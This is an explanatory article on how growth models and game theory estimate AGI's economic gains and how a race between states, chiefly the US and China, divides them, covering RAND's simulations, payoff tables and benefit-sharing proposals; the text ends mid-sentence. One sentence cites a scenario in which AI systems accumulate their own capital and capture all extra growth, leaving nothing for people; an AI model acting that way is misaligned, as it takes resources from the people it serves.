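# Economic growth from AGI under cooperation and competition between states: how the gains are estimated and divided

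## How a growth model turns AGI into national output

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all or nearly all of the economically valuable tasks that people can do. Economists estimate its effect on an economy with growth models, which are sets of equations that calculate a country's output year by year from its workers, machines and technology. Several models published in 2025 and 2026 cover two or more countries, usually the United States and China. Economists use them to estimate how much AGI would add to output, which country would receive the gain, and how much would be lost to rivalry. The results differ enormously, mostly because of a few assumptions.

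### Output, growth and compounding

The usual measure of a country's output is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services produced inside its borders in a year. "Final" means that the flour in a loaf counts once, as part of the loaf. Economists normally strip out inflation, so that growth means more output and not higher prices.

Growth compounds because each year's increase builds on the last. An economy that grows 2% a year is 1.49 times as large after 20 years (1.02 to the power of 20), while one that grows 4% a year is 2.19 times as large. The gap between the two rates, called the growth differential, is 2 percentage points. If both economies start at the same size, the faster-growing one is 47% larger after 20 years.

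The meaning of a forecast depends on whether it concerns the level of GDP or its growth rate. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists estimates of AI's effect on the level, including a Goldman Sachs estimate of 7% after ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. The highest estimate on the list is a level 45% higher after ten years. The same chapter also cites a 2001 calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, in which output grows 45% every year once AI can do all human tasks. Ten years of that growth would multiply output by 41. The two results differ because AI replaces people completely in Hanson's calculation and only partly in the level estimate.

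### Capital, labour and technology

A production function is a formula that gives output from the inputs an economy has. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, uses a standard one for a world in which AI remains a tool:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

Y is output. K is capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment, and L is the number of workers. A is the level of technology, which raises what each worker can produce. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly one third.

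Doubling both the machines and the workers doubles output, but doubling the machines alone raises it by only 26%, since 2 to the power of one third is 1.26. Because the same people have more equipment to run, each further machine adds less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns.

A second equation gives the growth of capital. Each year the economy invests a share s of its output in new machines, and a share δ of the old ones wears out:

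change in K = s × Y − δ × K

Together, the two equations imply that growth eventually stops if workers and technology stay fixed. Suppose both stay at 1, the economy reinvests 20% of its output, and 5% of its machines wear out each year. With 1 unit of capital, output is 1. The economy builds 0.20 units of new machines and loses 0.05, so capital grows 15% that year. By the time capital reaches 8 units, output has only doubled to 2. The economy then builds 0.40 units a year and loses 0.40, so all its investment goes to replacing worn-out machines. If it reinvested 40% of output instead, growth would still stop, at an output of about 2.8.

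Real economies keep growing because they add workers and improve their technology. The White House notes that in rich countries, which already have a lot of capital, growth comes mainly from better technology. But improving technology takes human researchers. Sytsma builds in the finding that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so steady progress needs an ever larger research workforce. Human labour therefore limits research as well as production, and the model's projections have US population growth slowing from about 0.7% a year in 2025 to 0.5% by 2045.

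### When machines can do the work

In the other world that Sytsma models, AI systems work as autonomous agents, and the production function gains a term:

Y = K^α × [A × (L_H + ω × L_AI)]^(1 − α)

L_H is the number of human workers, L_AI the number of AI agents, and ω the number of people whose work one agent can do. Sytsma draws ω from a range of 1 to 10. The plus sign means that agents can replace people in any job, which economists call perfect substitution. Sytsma chose this assumption to give a strong upper bound on growth.

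The number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware, which firms buy with part of their output. So labour, which used to grow only as fast as the population, now grows with investment. Once agents far outnumber people, doubling both machines and hardware doubles output, so investment no longer has diminishing returns.

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, reduces this limiting case to one line. If machines do every task, output is simply proportional to capital, Y = q × K, where q is the yearly output of one unit of machinery. The growth rate is then

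g = s × q − δ

and it stays at that level for as long as nothing else runs short. The central value in Latham-Proença's calculations is 18% a year, taken from a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. There q is 0.5, machines wear out at 10% a year, and the economy reinvests 56% of its output: 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18. That investment share is very high. With the same machines and a share of 25%, growth would be 2.5% a year, hardly more than rich countries manage today. Full automation makes fast growth possible, but how fast depends on how much of the proceeds people are willing to plough back.

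Growth could be even faster if AI also does the research, because A then rises more quickly as output rises. The growth rate itself may keep increasing, which is called superexponential growth. But land, energy and materials could hold growth back, because investment cannot easily multiply them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets this problem aside by assuming that enough investment will supply the energy and hardware. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) gives physical capital more weight. Once human thinking is no longer essential, compute and robots become the scarce input in its account, and their supply may limit output.

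### How much has to be automated

Everything so far compares no substitution with complete substitution. What happens in between is the most contested point in this field.

In Latham-Proença's model, production requires a long list of tasks, and machines do a fraction f of them. That fraction is also the exponent on capital, so returns to capital diminish more slowly as automation spreads. If machines take on half of the tasks that people still do, growth reaches 7.7% a year; at three quarters it reaches 12.1%, and at all of them 18%. The 7.7% and 12.1% figures are interpolated between today's 2% and the 18%, which is borrowed from elsewhere, along a curve whose shape is assumed. Under these assumptions, partial automation brings a large part of the gain.

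Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, project much slower growth. The difference comes from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers can make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one between tasks, which makes each task a "weak link". In an economy with two equally important tasks and an elasticity of one half, total output would only double if AI made the output of one task infinite, because the other task would still limit it. In a model with an elasticity of exactly one, like Latham-Proença's, the same change would make total output infinite.

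Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, US private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the growth therefore came from automating more tasks rather than from improving the machines on tasks already automated. To date the automation of each task, they relied on queries to ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". They then run the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also concludes that the large gains will be delayed, because faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

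AI need not be a perfect substitute for people, however. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that accumulating machines can sustain growth without any technical progress if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole is high enough, somewhere above one, but not if it is below one. The choice of elasticity therefore determines much of a model's result.

### Three assumptions that recur

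Add a second country and the speed at which technology spreads begins to matter too. Three assumptions then do most of the work in the models:

- **Labour substitution:** the more tasks AI can do without people, the more total output can grow, and the more each country's part of it depends on its stock of machines instead of its number of workers.
- **Reinvestment:** a country that puts more of its extra output into chips, power, machines and research gives up consumption now for higher output later, and pulls away from a rival that reinvests less.
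- **Diffusion:** when technology spreads quickly by trade, copying, licensing or theft, world output rises because more countries can use it, while the leader's share tends to shrink.

Diffusion, the spread of technology, is worth taking seriously because differences in productivity account for about two-thirds of the differences in income per person between countries, according to figures cited in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025). *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a leader and a follower. In the model, diffusion erodes an early lead while reinvestment compounds it, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

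### Whose gain

"Gaining from AGI" can mean a rise in world output, in a country's own output, or in its share of the world total. In a world of two countries that each start with an output of 100, suppose one grows 4% a year for 20 years and the other 2%. Their outputs reach 219 and 149, and world output rises from 200 to 368. The slower-growing country has an absolute gain of 49% but a relative loss, because its share falls from 50% to 40%. Whether its government should consider this a good result depends on whether it cares about living standards or power.

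Even without AGI, the European Union's share of world GDP fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, according to IMF figures quoted by the White House. Europeans grew richer over the same period, but the rest of the world grew faster.

A country's output also differs from its residents' income. Gross national income starts from GDP, adds what residents earn abroad, and subtracts what foreigners earn inside the country. Suppose an American firm owns a data centre in the Gulf that adds $10 billion a year to the host country's GDP. Of that, $2 billion goes to local wages and taxes, and the firm keeps $8 billion as profit. The host's national income rises by only $2 billion, and the other $8 billion counts towards American national income but not American GDP. If the firm had served the same customers from a data centre in Texas, the sales would have been exports and would have counted in American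 GDP as well.

For AI these sums could be large. The White House puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 74%, as of May 2025, and the US share of ChatGPT traffic at only 19%. Growth models mostly compute only output. Latham-Proença lists trade, capital flows and the ownership of AI capital among the things the calculation omits, and says that any of them could widen or narrow the gap between countries. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes an extreme case of ownership in which output soars but AI systems accumulate their own capital and capture all the extra growth, leaving none for people.

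### Payoffs, equilibrium and the meanings of cooperation

A growth model gives the consequences of a policy. Researchers use game theory to work out which policy each state would choose, starting with a payoff table. In this invented example, two states each choose a slow or a fast route to AGI. The first number in each cell is State 1's payoff, and the second is State 2's.

| | State 2: slow | State 2: fast |
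|---|---|---|
| **State 1: slow** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **State 1: fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a cell where neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. Both going slow is an equilibrium because a state that switched to fast would drop from 4 to 3. Both going fast is another because a state that switched to slow would drop from 2 to 1. The states can therefore end up in the worse equilibrium, each racing because the other does. If each 3 were a 5, a state would do best by going fast while its rival went slow. Both going fast would then be the only equilibrium, making the game a prisoner's dilemma.

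The same agreement can raise both states' numbers if those numbers measure each country's own output, but not if they measure shares of world output, because the shares always add up to 100%.

"Cooperation" also has several meanings. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), it means that both countries keep to a slower baseline pace and do not cut back on managing risk. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) contrasts it with sabotage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) use it to mean international control over the development of superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability. In trade models, it means open exchange of goods and technology, as opposed to decoupling, which cuts those links. Governments also use the word for alliances, whose members may still compete with countries outside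 them. The White House, for example, describes Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains between the United States and friendly countries, in a chapter that also calls for American dominance in AI.

The source of the benefit from cooperation also differs. In Abraham and colleagues' game, two countries that both go slow get no more output from AGI than two that race, but they avoid a shared loss from catastrophe. In Root's opening game, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth. Open trade gives countries access to foreign chips, services and ideas. Two estimates of the losses from rivalry can be compared only if both define the absence of rivalry in the same way.

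## How large the gain could be: RAND's comparison of AI tools and AI agents

In October 2025 RAND published Sytsma's estimate of what AGI would add to a single advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. Sytsma compares two futures. In Tool World, AI systems are still narrow assistants, like today's, and only help people with their work. In Agent World, which represents AGI or something beyond it, AI systems can do any job at least as well as a person, without supervision, and firms can add more of them by buying hardware. Sytsma treats the two as outer limits and expects reality to fall between them.

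Both worlds start with the same output, machines, population and technology, mostly set to US values. They differ in that AI can replace workers and researchers only in Agent World.

### From chips to workers to ideas

Output follows the production functions introduced earlier, with a capital share α of 0.35. The one for Tool World counts only human workers, and the one for Agent World adds the term ω × L_AI for the agents. What remains to explain is where the agents come from. The economy spends a share s_C of its output on computing hardware, K_C, at a price P_C, and a share δ_C of the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year:

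change in K_C = s_C × Y / P_C − δ_C × K_C

L_AI = χ × K_C

The factor χ (chi) is the number of full-time agents that one unit of hardware can run. Sytsma assumes that the price of computing falls by 15% a year, so a dollar buys about 26 times as much in 2045 as in 2025. From the takeoff year, which falls between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help build and improve other agents, and χ rises as computing gets cheaper. In the strongest version, χ rises in proportion, so a dollar of hardware supports over 600 times as many agents in 2045 as in 2025.

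Output, hardware and agents therefore feed one another, a loop that Tool World lacks.

Technology, A, grows through research:

change in A = λ × R × A^φ

R is the research effort, counted in human researchers. λ is a constant, which Sytsma sets so that productivity starts out growing by 0.9% a year. The exponent φ, set at 0.45, represents the finding that ideas get harder to find. Because it is below one, the same number of researchers adds a smaller percentage to A as A grows. Once A has doubled, a given effort yields growth about a third slower. (Sytsma's text treats a higher φ as making ideas harder to find, which would require a minus sign in front of it. With a minus sign the slowdown is steeper.)

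The two worlds differ in what counts as research effort:

Tool World: R = (1 + ψ_tool) × L_R

Agent World: R = L_R + ψ_agent × L_R,AI

L_R is the number of human researchers, who make up 0.5% of the workforce at the start. In Tool World, AI makes each of them 10% to 90% more productive. This speeds up research once, after which R can grow only as fast as the number of human researchers. In Agent World, R can grow as fast as the number of agents, each of which counts as 1 to 20 people (1 to 10 elsewhere in the RAND report).

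### The average run and the typical run

Sytsma simulated both worlds 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from set ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

| | Median growth per year | Mean growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 4.6% | 5.8% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. Its output in 2045 averages about 3.6 times Tool World's.

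The 3.6-fold gap in 2045 is larger than the average growth rates imply because compounding gives the fastest runs disproportionate weight in the average of the 2045 levels. An economy that grows 5.8% a year for 20 years ends up only 2.1 times as large as one that grows 2.0%. In a set of ten runs, for example, Agent World might grow 2.6 percentage points a year faster than Tool World in nine and 14.6 points faster in the tenth. The mean difference would then be 3.8 points and the median 2.6, as in the report. The nine slower economies would end up about 1.65 times as large as Tool World and the fast one 14.5 times, for an average of 2.9. A few even faster runs would raise the average to 3.6.

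The report does contain such runs. In some, the growth difference exceeds 10 percentage points a year, and in the most extreme, Agent World's output in 2045 is several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's. There cannot be many runs that extreme. If 1,000 ratios average 3.55, they add up to 3,550. Nearly every run adds at least 1 to that total, so Agent World could end up 1,000 times larger in at most two runs.

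RAND's summary page describes the Agent World economy as "nearly four times larger" by 2045, but the median growth difference would make it only about 1.65 times as large. An economy 65% larger after 20 years is still an enormous gain. Sytsma compares an advantage of 3 percentage points a year to moving from moderate growth to that of the East Asian "miracle" economies, and the advantage in the median run is only slightly smaller.

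Tool World grows faster in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In those runs, each agent needs a lot of hardware and the economy buys little of it. The equations also give Tool World a small advantage in research, because AI assistance multiplies the effort of its human researchers, while the Agent World equation adds the agents but omits this multiplier.

### The inputs behind the result

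To find out which inputs matter most, Sytsma trained a statistical model to predict the growth difference from the inputs. He then shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling χ, the number of agents per unit of hardware, worsened the predictions most. The share of output invested in computing and the productivity of agents in research also mattered a great deal, and the other inputs mattered much less.

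Nobody has measured χ, the number of hardware units one agent needs, and Sytsma's range of 100 to 100,000 is hard to justify. A unit is one petaFLOP-day, the work that a processor performing 10^15 operations a second does in a day. The benchmark behind the range is an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. But a brain working at that speed for 5.7 hours a day, the average over a full-time US working year, would use only about a quarter of a unit. Even the low end of the range is about 400 times that amount, and the report gives no reason for the difference. Agent World would grow faster if agents needed less hardware.

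Investment in computing ranges from 0.3% to 10% of GDP. The lower figure is close to the world's annualised spending on cloud infrastructure at the end of 2024, and the upper is roughly the scale of a wartime mobilisation. Much of the estimated gain therefore depends on reinvestment, which a government can influence, as well as on what AI can do.

Small changes in φ have a large effect on the growth difference. Large numbers of AI researchers might get in each other's way or organise their work better than people do, and either would change φ. Sytsma allows φ to move by at most 0.03 in each direction. Near the middle of that range, a change of 0.01 moves the growth difference by nearly 1 percentage point a year, and towards the edges by up to 3 points. No evidence exists on the size or direction of the change in φ.

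Growth is fastest in runs where agents take over almost all research. When they make up at least 90% of researchers, Agent World grows at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045, but growth rises only slightly when they make up less than a quarter. Most of the acceleration in the high-adoption runs comes after 2040, when the number of agents outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Sytsma infers that a country that only partly adopts agents may capture only a fraction of the benefits.

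The simulations are weak evidence for this inference. Sytsma did not vary the agents' share of research as a separate policy, and the share depends on the model's other inputs. It exceeds 90% in the runs where agents are cheap and plentiful, which also raises output in factories and offices. Some runs contain thousands of times more agents than people, and the model has no explicit limit on the electricity available to run them.

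### The price of waiting

Sytsma also calculated what it would be worth to reach the takeoff one year sooner. For each run he added up the extra output through 2045 and converted it into its value in 2025 with a discount rate, which makes later output count for less. At a rate of 8%, a dollar of output in 2045 counts as 21 cents. The results are multiples of one year's GDP in 2025:

| Discount rate | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
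|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| 8% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 12% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

At 8% the median is 60% of a year's GDP, or about 5% for each month. Sytsma puts a month at roughly $1.4 trillion for the United States. On this estimate, if two governments agreed to hold AGI back for six months, each would give up output worth about 30% of its annual GDP. A government that broke the agreement would recover that output, which gives it a motive to race even without a first-mover advantage, the extra gain from reaching AGI before a rival. Sytsma models an economy with no rival, so the estimate measures only the absolute gain from having AGI sooner.

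Part of this sum is not due to AI, however, because the formula credits each year with the following year's output and so brings forward all growth, including growth that would have happened anyway. Under the same formula, an economy growing 2% a year with no takeoff would score about 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15 at the three discount rates, almost exactly matching the 5th percentile. At the 8% discount rate, about a third of the median is therefore ordinary growth. Subtracting it leaves around 40% of GDP for a year's delay, or a little over 3% a month. But the calculation stops in 2045, which makes the estimate too low, because an economy that started a year late would still be behind after that.

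Sytsma also calculated how much the safety of Tool World would have to be worth for a government to give up agents altogether until 2045. A government that hardly minds risk would need benefits worth 2.8 times the GDP of 2025. A very cautious one would need only 1.2 times, because it gives little weight to the rare runs with very large gains. That is also the cost of a 24-month delay at 5% of GDP a month. Sytsma considers this a fairly low threshold if the benefits include a smaller chance of human extinction. The threshold rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP if the growth advantage of agents continues beyond 2045.

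All of these figures measure only benefits. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and do what people want, and that the economy absorbs them without mass unemployment or unrest. The model contains no catastrophe, so it leaves out the value of a slower pace that would make one less likely. It also has no trade, copying of technology or conflict, so it doesn't estimate how two countries would divide the gain. Sytsma's later RAND model adds a second bloc.

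### Between 0.66% in a decade and 18% a year

Other estimates lie far above and far below these. Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), which summarizes a talk by the economist Nick Bloom, gives the two ends of the range. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, projects growth of 10% to 20% a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a total of about 0.5% of additional growth over a decade.

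Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the rise in total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The method is to multiply the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the inputs beside those of two other studies. One is by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024). The other is by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute with three scenarios, two of which appear here:

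| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, modest | Korinek and colleagues, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of those that AI takes on | 23% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Cost saving (log scale in the last two columns) | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share of income | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% |
| Rise in productivity | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

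The estimates in the first two columns use the same formula but differ tenfold because Aghion and Bunel use a higher value for every input. Acemoglu thinks that even 0.66% may be too high, since the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Allowing for harder tasks brings the figure below 0.53%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu still put it at roughly 0.55% in June 2026.

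Acemoglu's calculation relies on existing studies of which tasks AI can do and how much it saves. It yields a single rise in the level of productivity and doesn't include agents that multiply as output grows, so it is not an estimate for AGI. It is more comparable to Tool World, where AI adds about 0.2 points a year to GDP growth, against 0.07 points of productivity growth in Acemoglu's calculation. The two estimates for AI as a tool are therefore much closer than the headlines suggest.

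At the upper end is the 18% a year that Latham-Proença borrowed for full automation. It comes from Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, who define AGI as AI that can perform all tasks that humans can. They derive the 56% investment share from what households would choose. Once machines can do everything, an extra unit of capital produces A units of output a year, of which δ goes to replace wear. (A is the productivity of capital here, not the level of technology.) A household that saves one more unit therefore earns A − δ. People prefer consumption now to consumption later at a rate of ρ a year, which reduces the reward for waiting to A − δ − ρ. They will also be richer later, so an extra unit will be worth less to them: for each 1% of growth its value falls by η%. Households save up to the point where the two effects balance, at η × g = A − δ − ρ, or

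g = (A − ρ − δ) / η

Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5, ρ at 0.04, δ at 0.10 and η at 2. Growth is then (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18, or 18% a year. In the long run, output and capital grow at this rate too.

The result is very sensitive to A. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 units a year instead of 0.5, growth would be 8%, and at 0.2 it would be 3%. Latham-Proença uses the 18% growth rate as a published benchmark, not an empirical estimate, because no credible figure exists for the productivity of an automated capital stock made up of robots, data centres, power stations and mines. With an investment share of 25% and depreciation of 5%, a unit of capital would have to produce 0.92 units a year to sustain 18% growth.

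Korinek and Suh simulate full automation arriving after 20 years and after 5 years. Growth reaches 18% in both cases, compared with about 2% in a business-as-usual scenario where machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. In both full-automation cases, wages collapse before machines can do every task, so nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital. In an extension of the model, an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, eventually stops growth.

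Agents can do every job in Agent World too, but its mean growth is only 5.8%, for two reasons. The economy in Sytsma's model invests 20% to 30% of output in ordinary capital and at most 10% in computing. The average also covers all 20 years, including the early ones when there are still few agents.

The 2026 estimates still differ widely. Korinek and colleagues put US GDP in 2030 at 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% above its path without AI in their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, and attach no probabilities to them. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows 15% a year. Faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity in all three scenarios, because physical tasks such as experiments still hold it back. This may not conflict with Sytsma, whose fastest runs depend on automated research, because those runs accelerate after 2040 and Korinek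 and colleagues stop at 2030. They also leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and regard their figure for research as a likely lower bound. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes the range of estimates to different assumptions about how many tasks AI covers, how much tasks depend on one another, how fast firms adopt AI and reorganise, and whether AI speeds up innovation. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that AI insiders and economists may disagree because they start from different beliefs about the world rather than about AI, which would be harder to resolve. The two groups have stayed far apart even when they had an incentive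 to find common ground.

The most direct criticism of the high forecasts comes from two economists who expect AI's abilities to keep exploding. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that standard theory permits growth above 10% a year. They consider it extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, because it requires five things at once:

- automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy;
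- people have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, and not shift to goods that still need human work or scarce materials;
- firms have to find buyers for the extra output and invest to produce it;
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value;
- AI has to automate research.

Sytsma builds most of this list into Agent World as assumptions. Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4% to 5% a year as a more reasonable baseline, which would still double output in about 15 years. Agent World's median of 4.6% is within that range, so their objection applies more to the few very fast runs that raise the average than to the typical run. Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

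## A two-country race as a prisoner's dilemma

The estimates so far describe an economy with no rival. A government with a rival must also consider which country will get AGI first and whether hurrying makes AGI more dangerous. Abraham and colleagues reduce this problem to a game between two identical countries. Their definition of AGI covers military as well as economic tasks, and they assume payoffs much larger than those of current AI.

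### The payoff table

Each government chooses once, without knowing what the other will do, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from managing risk. One of the two countries then develops AGI. Neither can sabotage the other, as countries can in Root's games. Four numbers determine the outcome:

- A is the payoff of the country that gets AGI first.
- B is the payoff of the other country, which adopts the technology later.
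- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. It is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost of the added danger, such as misuse, loss of control or war between great powers. Each country bears c in full if either of them accelerates.

A country's expected payoff is then:

| | Its rival holds back | Its rival accelerates |
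|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **It accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival holds back, accelerating pays when the lower left entry is larger than the upper left one, which simplifies to

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by what a country gains by winning instead of losing. If the rival accelerates, the country bears the cost c whether or not it accelerates too, so c does not affect the comparison. Accelerating is then always the better choice, because x is below one half and A is larger than B.

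When the inequality holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries accelerate, and each is worse off by c than if both had held back. When c is larger than the inequality's left side, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, and both countries prefer restraint. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

Suppose A is 100, B is 60 and x is 0.3. The left side is then 0.2 × 40 = 8, and the type of game depends on whether c is above or below 8:

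| | c = 5 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 80 each | 80 each |
| One accelerates | 83 for the racer, 67 for the other | 78 for the racer, 62 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 75 each | 70 each |

If c is 5, a country that expects its rival to hold back can get 83 instead of 80 by racing, so neither country can rely much on a promise of mutual restraint. If c is 10, racing alone yields only 78, so neither has a reason to break the promise.

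The two countries may still race out of mistrust. When c is 10, holding back leaves a country 2 points better off than racing if its rival also holds back, and 8 points worse off if the rival races. It should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too. The required confidence is (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c, so it falls to 20% if c is 40. A greater shared danger reduces the trust needed for restraint, but both countries racing always remains an equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint requires each country to be able to verify what the other is doing.

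### What racing does to output

World output from AGI is A + B, or 160 in the example, whichever country wins. Racing can only change how the countries split that output and impose the shared cost, c, on both. If c is 5, a country that races alone gains 3 points, and its rival loses 13.

If governments care only about their lead over the other country, winning is worth 40 and losing is worth −40, and c cancels out because both countries bear it equally. A country that races while the other holds back raises its expected lead from 0 to 16, however large the danger. Restraint can be stable only if governments value their own absolute gain.

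Faster diffusion weakens the motive to race. If the losing country can adopt AGI quickly, B rises and winning brings less of an advantage. With c at 5, restraint becomes stable once B exceeds 75. World output also rises, provided that A does not fall. Policies that keep a rival from using the finished technology lower B and strengthen the motive to race.

The payoffs don't depend on when AGI arrives. If racing made AGI arrive sooner, the value of earlier arrival would offset part of c. If that value exceeded c, both countries would be better off racing. Abraham and colleagues consider a negative c implausible, but they count only the danger in c, not the value of earlier arrival.

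### Paying the loser

Governments could also narrow the gap by agreeing that the winner will pay the loser a transfer T. The RAND model doesn't include this payment, but it is simple to add. The winner keeps A − T and the loser receives B + T, so the gap becomes A − B − 2T. With c at 5, restraint is stable if 0.2 × (40 − 2T) is less than 5, which requires T to exceed 7.5. The loser then ends up with at least 67.5 of the 160 points, or 42%.

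The promise doesn't change either country's expected payoff beforehand, because each is as likely to receive the transfer as to pay it. Mutual restraint is therefore still worth 80 to each country.

The required share is similar in a different model by Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. There the country that deploys AGI first pays an investment cost I, and the other receives a share S of AGI's value. AGI is safe with probability π, and otherwise each country loses D. Tan calculates the share at which the leader would deploy no earlier than a planner who counted both countries' losses:

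S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

If the expected loss (1 − π)D is twice the investment, the follower must get 40%. As the expected loss grows, S* approaches one half.

Actual proposals for sharing between states are less precise about amounts. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things a leading country could share: the resources for building AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished systems; and money from profits or taxes. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists what the United States might offer, including financial aid, monitored access to models one to three generations behind the best, and technology useful mainly for defence. It also separates sharing benefits from sharing power. To persuade China to give up its most advanced AI development, the United States might have to give it some control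 over American systems, because China would otherwise have little protection if the Americans later broke the deal.

However, most plans would not pay the rival. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, a proposal from Oxford, combines redistribution and technology transfer with limits on dangerous capabilities, and focuses mainly on poorer countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation, while the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models together. This plan could raise the payoff of countries that join, but it would lower B for a rival that stays outside.

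Existing pledges are also small. Dennis and colleagues cite an American partnership that promised $100 million for AI in developing countries, which is about two minutes of US output. China's Global AI Governance Initiative lists shared benefits as a principle. The larger sums under discussion in the United States would stay in the country. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% public stake in the major AI companies, worth $7 trillion. Such a fund would spread A among Americans without changing the gap between A and B.

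The main doubt about a transfer between rivals is whether the winner would pay. Once a country has AGI, keeping the promise only costs it money. Ordinary penalties may not help. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that a country close to a decisive advantage could break nearly any commitment with little consequence. If its rivals expect this, they won't sign. The paper's suggested remedies include international inspection, assets held in escrow, and small steps that either side can reverse. China might, for example, halt its AI programme without dismantling it. But escrow works only if the winner still wants the assets after AGI has made it far richer.

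A country can avoid this problem by sharing before anyone has won. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up. That would bring B close to A without relying on a later payment. The economy could still grow during the slowdown. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, describes economic growth in that period as "roughly doubling every year".

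But Dennis and colleagues point out that sharing technology early with a country that is behind improves its chance of winning, and may draw it into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing money has this effect less directly than sharing chips or algorithms. They also warn that poorer countries which plan around promised benefits will be more vulnerable if the leader withdraws them.

Even a deal that would benefit both sides is costly to arrange. The parties have to agree how to divide intellectual property and joint gains, write the terms into a contract without revealing secrets, and check each other's compliance. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) concludes that direct cooperation is currently unprofitable and rare.

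### When governments choose again and again

Governments can revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, in which case the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress and play again. Each receives C if both hold back and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it receives F and the other receives E.

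If each country must choose one pace and keep to it, mutual restraint is stable when

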